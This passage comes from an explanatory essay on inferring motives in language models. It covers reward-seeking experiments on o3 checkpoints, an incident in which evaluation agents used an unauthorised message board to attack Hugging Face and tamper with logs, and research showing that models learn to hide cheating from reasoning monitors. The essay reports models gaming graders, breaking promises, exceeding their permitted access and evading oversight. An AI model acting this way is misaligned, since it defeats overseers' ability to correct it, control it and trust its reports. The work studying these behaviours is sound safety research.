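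The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the shopping program's preferences among tea, coffee and juice, whereas coin flips would produce one a quarter of the time. In small scenarios where a starting situation could lead to a good or a bad ending, the larger models also came closer to valuing the start as a means to the ending. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

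The most striking result was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody asked the model for this rate. Mazeika and colleagues calculated it by fitting a curve for each country,

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

where $N$ is the number of lives, and finding the numbers at which two countries' curves give equal utility. This makes the rate sensitive to how much the model cares about numbers at all. Suppose it rates any given number of Japanese lives 1.15 higher than the same number of American ones. If $a=1$ for both countries, the exchange rate is $e^{1.15}$, or about 3 to 1. If $a=0.5$, it is $e^{2.3}$, or about 10 to 1. A model that pays little attention to the number of lives can therefore get an extreme exchange rate from a mild preference.

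A more general criticism is that models' answers change with the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues say that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. They think the forced choices reveal a value that the denial hides. But the model might have no settled view, and its answer might simply depend on the form of the question. Goldstein and Levinstein had a similar worry about attributing desires to models whose behaviour changes with the wording of a prompt.

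Asking in both orders handles the simplest case, since a model that always answers "A" is scored as indifferent. It doesn't remove the effect of forcing a choice. A model that would call two outcomes equal if it could may still lean slightly towards one when it has to pick a letter, and consistent leanings will produce a consistent ranking. It would help to repeat the procedure with a "neither" option and several phrasings, and compare the rankings.

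This method best fits theories on which wanting something is judging it good, or having it appear good. On the action-based theory, choosing a letter is only a small part of the relevant behaviour, and the essay experiment described earlier found no sign that models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Someone who denies that machines have motives can still accept the fitted utilities as a compact way to predict a model's answers to similar questions, though the essay result gives reason to doubt that they predict much else.

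### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, ran the clearest experiment so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to serve users behaves the same way as one that aims to satisfy the grader, so a test has to put these two aims in conflict.

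One could write a prompt in which a grader rewards something other than what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model returned 4. But models often recognise such conflicts as tests. In one case, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users preferred. It may have cared about users, or it may have guessed what the testers hoped to see.

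Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training each model further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that treated a certain claim as true. In one screencast script, for example, graders treat list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python code, as a sign of expertise. The documents described only what various authorities wanted and left out how AI models behaved, because a model might simply imitate the behaviour described there.

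Teaching one belief at a time didn't work. For example, the researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law required list comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing them. In the same way, a model might adopt the grader's favourite style because it assumes that users like it too. To prevent this, the researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite claims and compared them:

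$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $R$ is how often a copy's work shows some feature $f$. In the first copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and another authority $D$ prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, they swap preferences. A model that ignores both has a gap of 0, one that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, and one that always follows the other authority has a gap of −1.

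The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. The features were three harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The team applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's model o3. This run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints aren't the o3 that the public used. Each checkpoint needed 36 retrained copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features and two directions.

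The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding tests grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The growth was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some of the other tests.

The team then used the method to study honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 runs for each case.

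| Checkpoint | Grader wants the task done, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task done |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint almost always kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Obedience to the company doesn't explain this, because the leadership wanted the task done in that condition. Before it read any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, which suggests that it already expected graders to reward finishing the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

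Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but on three of the four tests the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, as the original model had. They also tested models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tasks' tests, after training by the nonprofit Redwood Research. On one coding feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than this one way to cheat.

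The o3 result warrants caution because it comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and because retraining a model on documents may change more than the intended belief. The documents about one authority might also be more convincing than those about another. This could bias the size of a gap, but it is a poor explanation for a gap that grows from checkpoint to checkpoint, since every checkpoint was retrained on the same documents.

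vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too limited to produce reward-seeking. Perhaps the documents didn't change its beliefs enough, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise theirs many times and warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. For now, the evidence is that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, not that it generally does.

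The measure also doesn't distinguish a terminal goal from an instrumental one. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or only because approval protects it from modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that reinforcement learning would favour about equally. The same method could separate some of these motives. Researchers could teach a model that the grader's verdicts no longer affect its training. A model that wanted approval only for protection should then stop caring about it.

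The experiment fits Michael Smith's theory of desire best, because the researchers changed the model's belief about what would earn approval and watched whether its action changed. The experiment can't support Schroeder's theory, because the model receives no reward during the test and learns nothing from what it does.

Someone who denies that machines have motives, or even beliefs, can still accept all the numbers as predictions of how a model will act after training on certain documents. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) offers a vocabulary that would suit this reader. A *cognitive pattern* is a computation inside a model that influences its actions, and training can strengthen or weaken it. In these terms, the late checkpoint has a strong pattern that takes in information about grading and adjusts the model's output to match. This description supports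 the same practical warning that the model's honesty may not last if it receives information that nobody is grading honesty.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the training pressures behind these changes so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. One hypothesis that needs this kind of test, from the earlier essay *Physics of RL*, is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

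Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at tasks in one environment. A trick that works only in that environment could earn reward on all of them. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick can help on only 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards could help on all 10,000. In the essay's toy model, reasoning about reward can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes.

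This argument favours reward-seeking over narrow habits, but doesn't by itself favour it over a sincere desire to help the user. Helping the user is also a general strategy, and it earns just as much reward wherever the grader rewards real help. The two strategies earn different rewards only where the grader makes mistakes, so the outcome should depend on how often it does, as well as on the variety of tasks. The o3 result fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it, because there was only one run. A proper test would be to train several copies of a model with the same computing power but different numbers of environments, and then measure each copy's grader gap. Someone could accept the result without believing that models want things, because it would concern only how common a trait becomes, and a trait can be any pattern of behaviour.

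### Inferring a motive from an incident

Researchers sometimes have to work out a motive after the event. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were working in separate environments on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. They found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, investigated with help from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and the team spent six days at OpenAI.

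According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the evaluation. But METR concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

The timing of the agents' work supports METR's explanation. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days researching together how to get the scorer to accept cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. This research would have been of little use to agents that only wanted correct answers, but agents that could already cheat and weren't sure their cheats would count had a good reason to find out how the scorer made its decisions.

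noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, which is an unusually rich record. But the 700 agents aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they read the same board and an agent might have taken up the question of the scorer only after others raised it. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to join, so the agents didn't all share the same motive. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were fakes, which is a good reason to give more weight to what the agents did than to what they wrote.

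Even if METR is right that the agents wanted to understand the scorer, they probably wanted this as a means to something else. They might have wanted to get a high score, to get reward, or to finish the task as they understood it. The incident alone doesn't show which, because understanding the scorer would have helped with all three. A controlled rerun could help distinguish these motives. If the agents received a full description of the scorer at the start and then showed no interest in breaking into anything, that would support METR's explanation. If they lost interest in the scorer when told that nobody would use their scores, that would suggest they had cared about the scores.

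METR's inference applies Dennett's intentional stance, since METR looked for the goal that makes the most sense of a long record of behaviour. It also fits the action-based theory of desire. For someone who denies that machines have motives, an explanation after the event is less useful than the o3 experiment, because it hasn't yet been used to make a prediction, as it would be in the rerun. METR itself put "motives" in quotation marks when it urged companies to investigate what lay behind such incidents and how training and deployment had produced it, as The Decoder reported.

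### When written reasoning stops revealing the motive

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is often the most direct evidence of what they are trying to do, but it is incomplete. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So at least 7% of transcripts contained such actions without explicit reasoning about graders.

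Some of the missing reasoning may be visible inside the network. Højmark and colleagues describe two findings by Anthropic. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled, a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. The second finding is stronger evidence because it shows that the representation affected what the model did. It doesn't show that the model wanted the grader's approval, since information about a grader can also help a model work out what a task requires.

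Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative about its motives. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a model training on coding tasks lost reward when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Anyone who judged it only by its reasoning would have overestimated how much it had improved. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers against putting strong training pressure directly on written reasoning.

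Reading a motive from written reasoning assumes something close to Davidson's theory of action, which holds that a reason explains an action only if it caused it. Okcu and colleagues found some support for this assumption in a small model, whose choices followed whatever reasoning they inserted. But a model that has learned to leave its cheating out of its written reasoning must be deciding to cheat by some other process. Its written reasoning then no longer guides what it does and is instead an incomplete record of it.

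Someone who denies that machines have motives can still find written reasoning useful without Davidson's theory, by treating a sentence about fooling the grader as a warning sign that often comes before cheating. This requires the relationship between the sentence and the cheating to stay the same, and in OpenAI's experiment that relationship changed.
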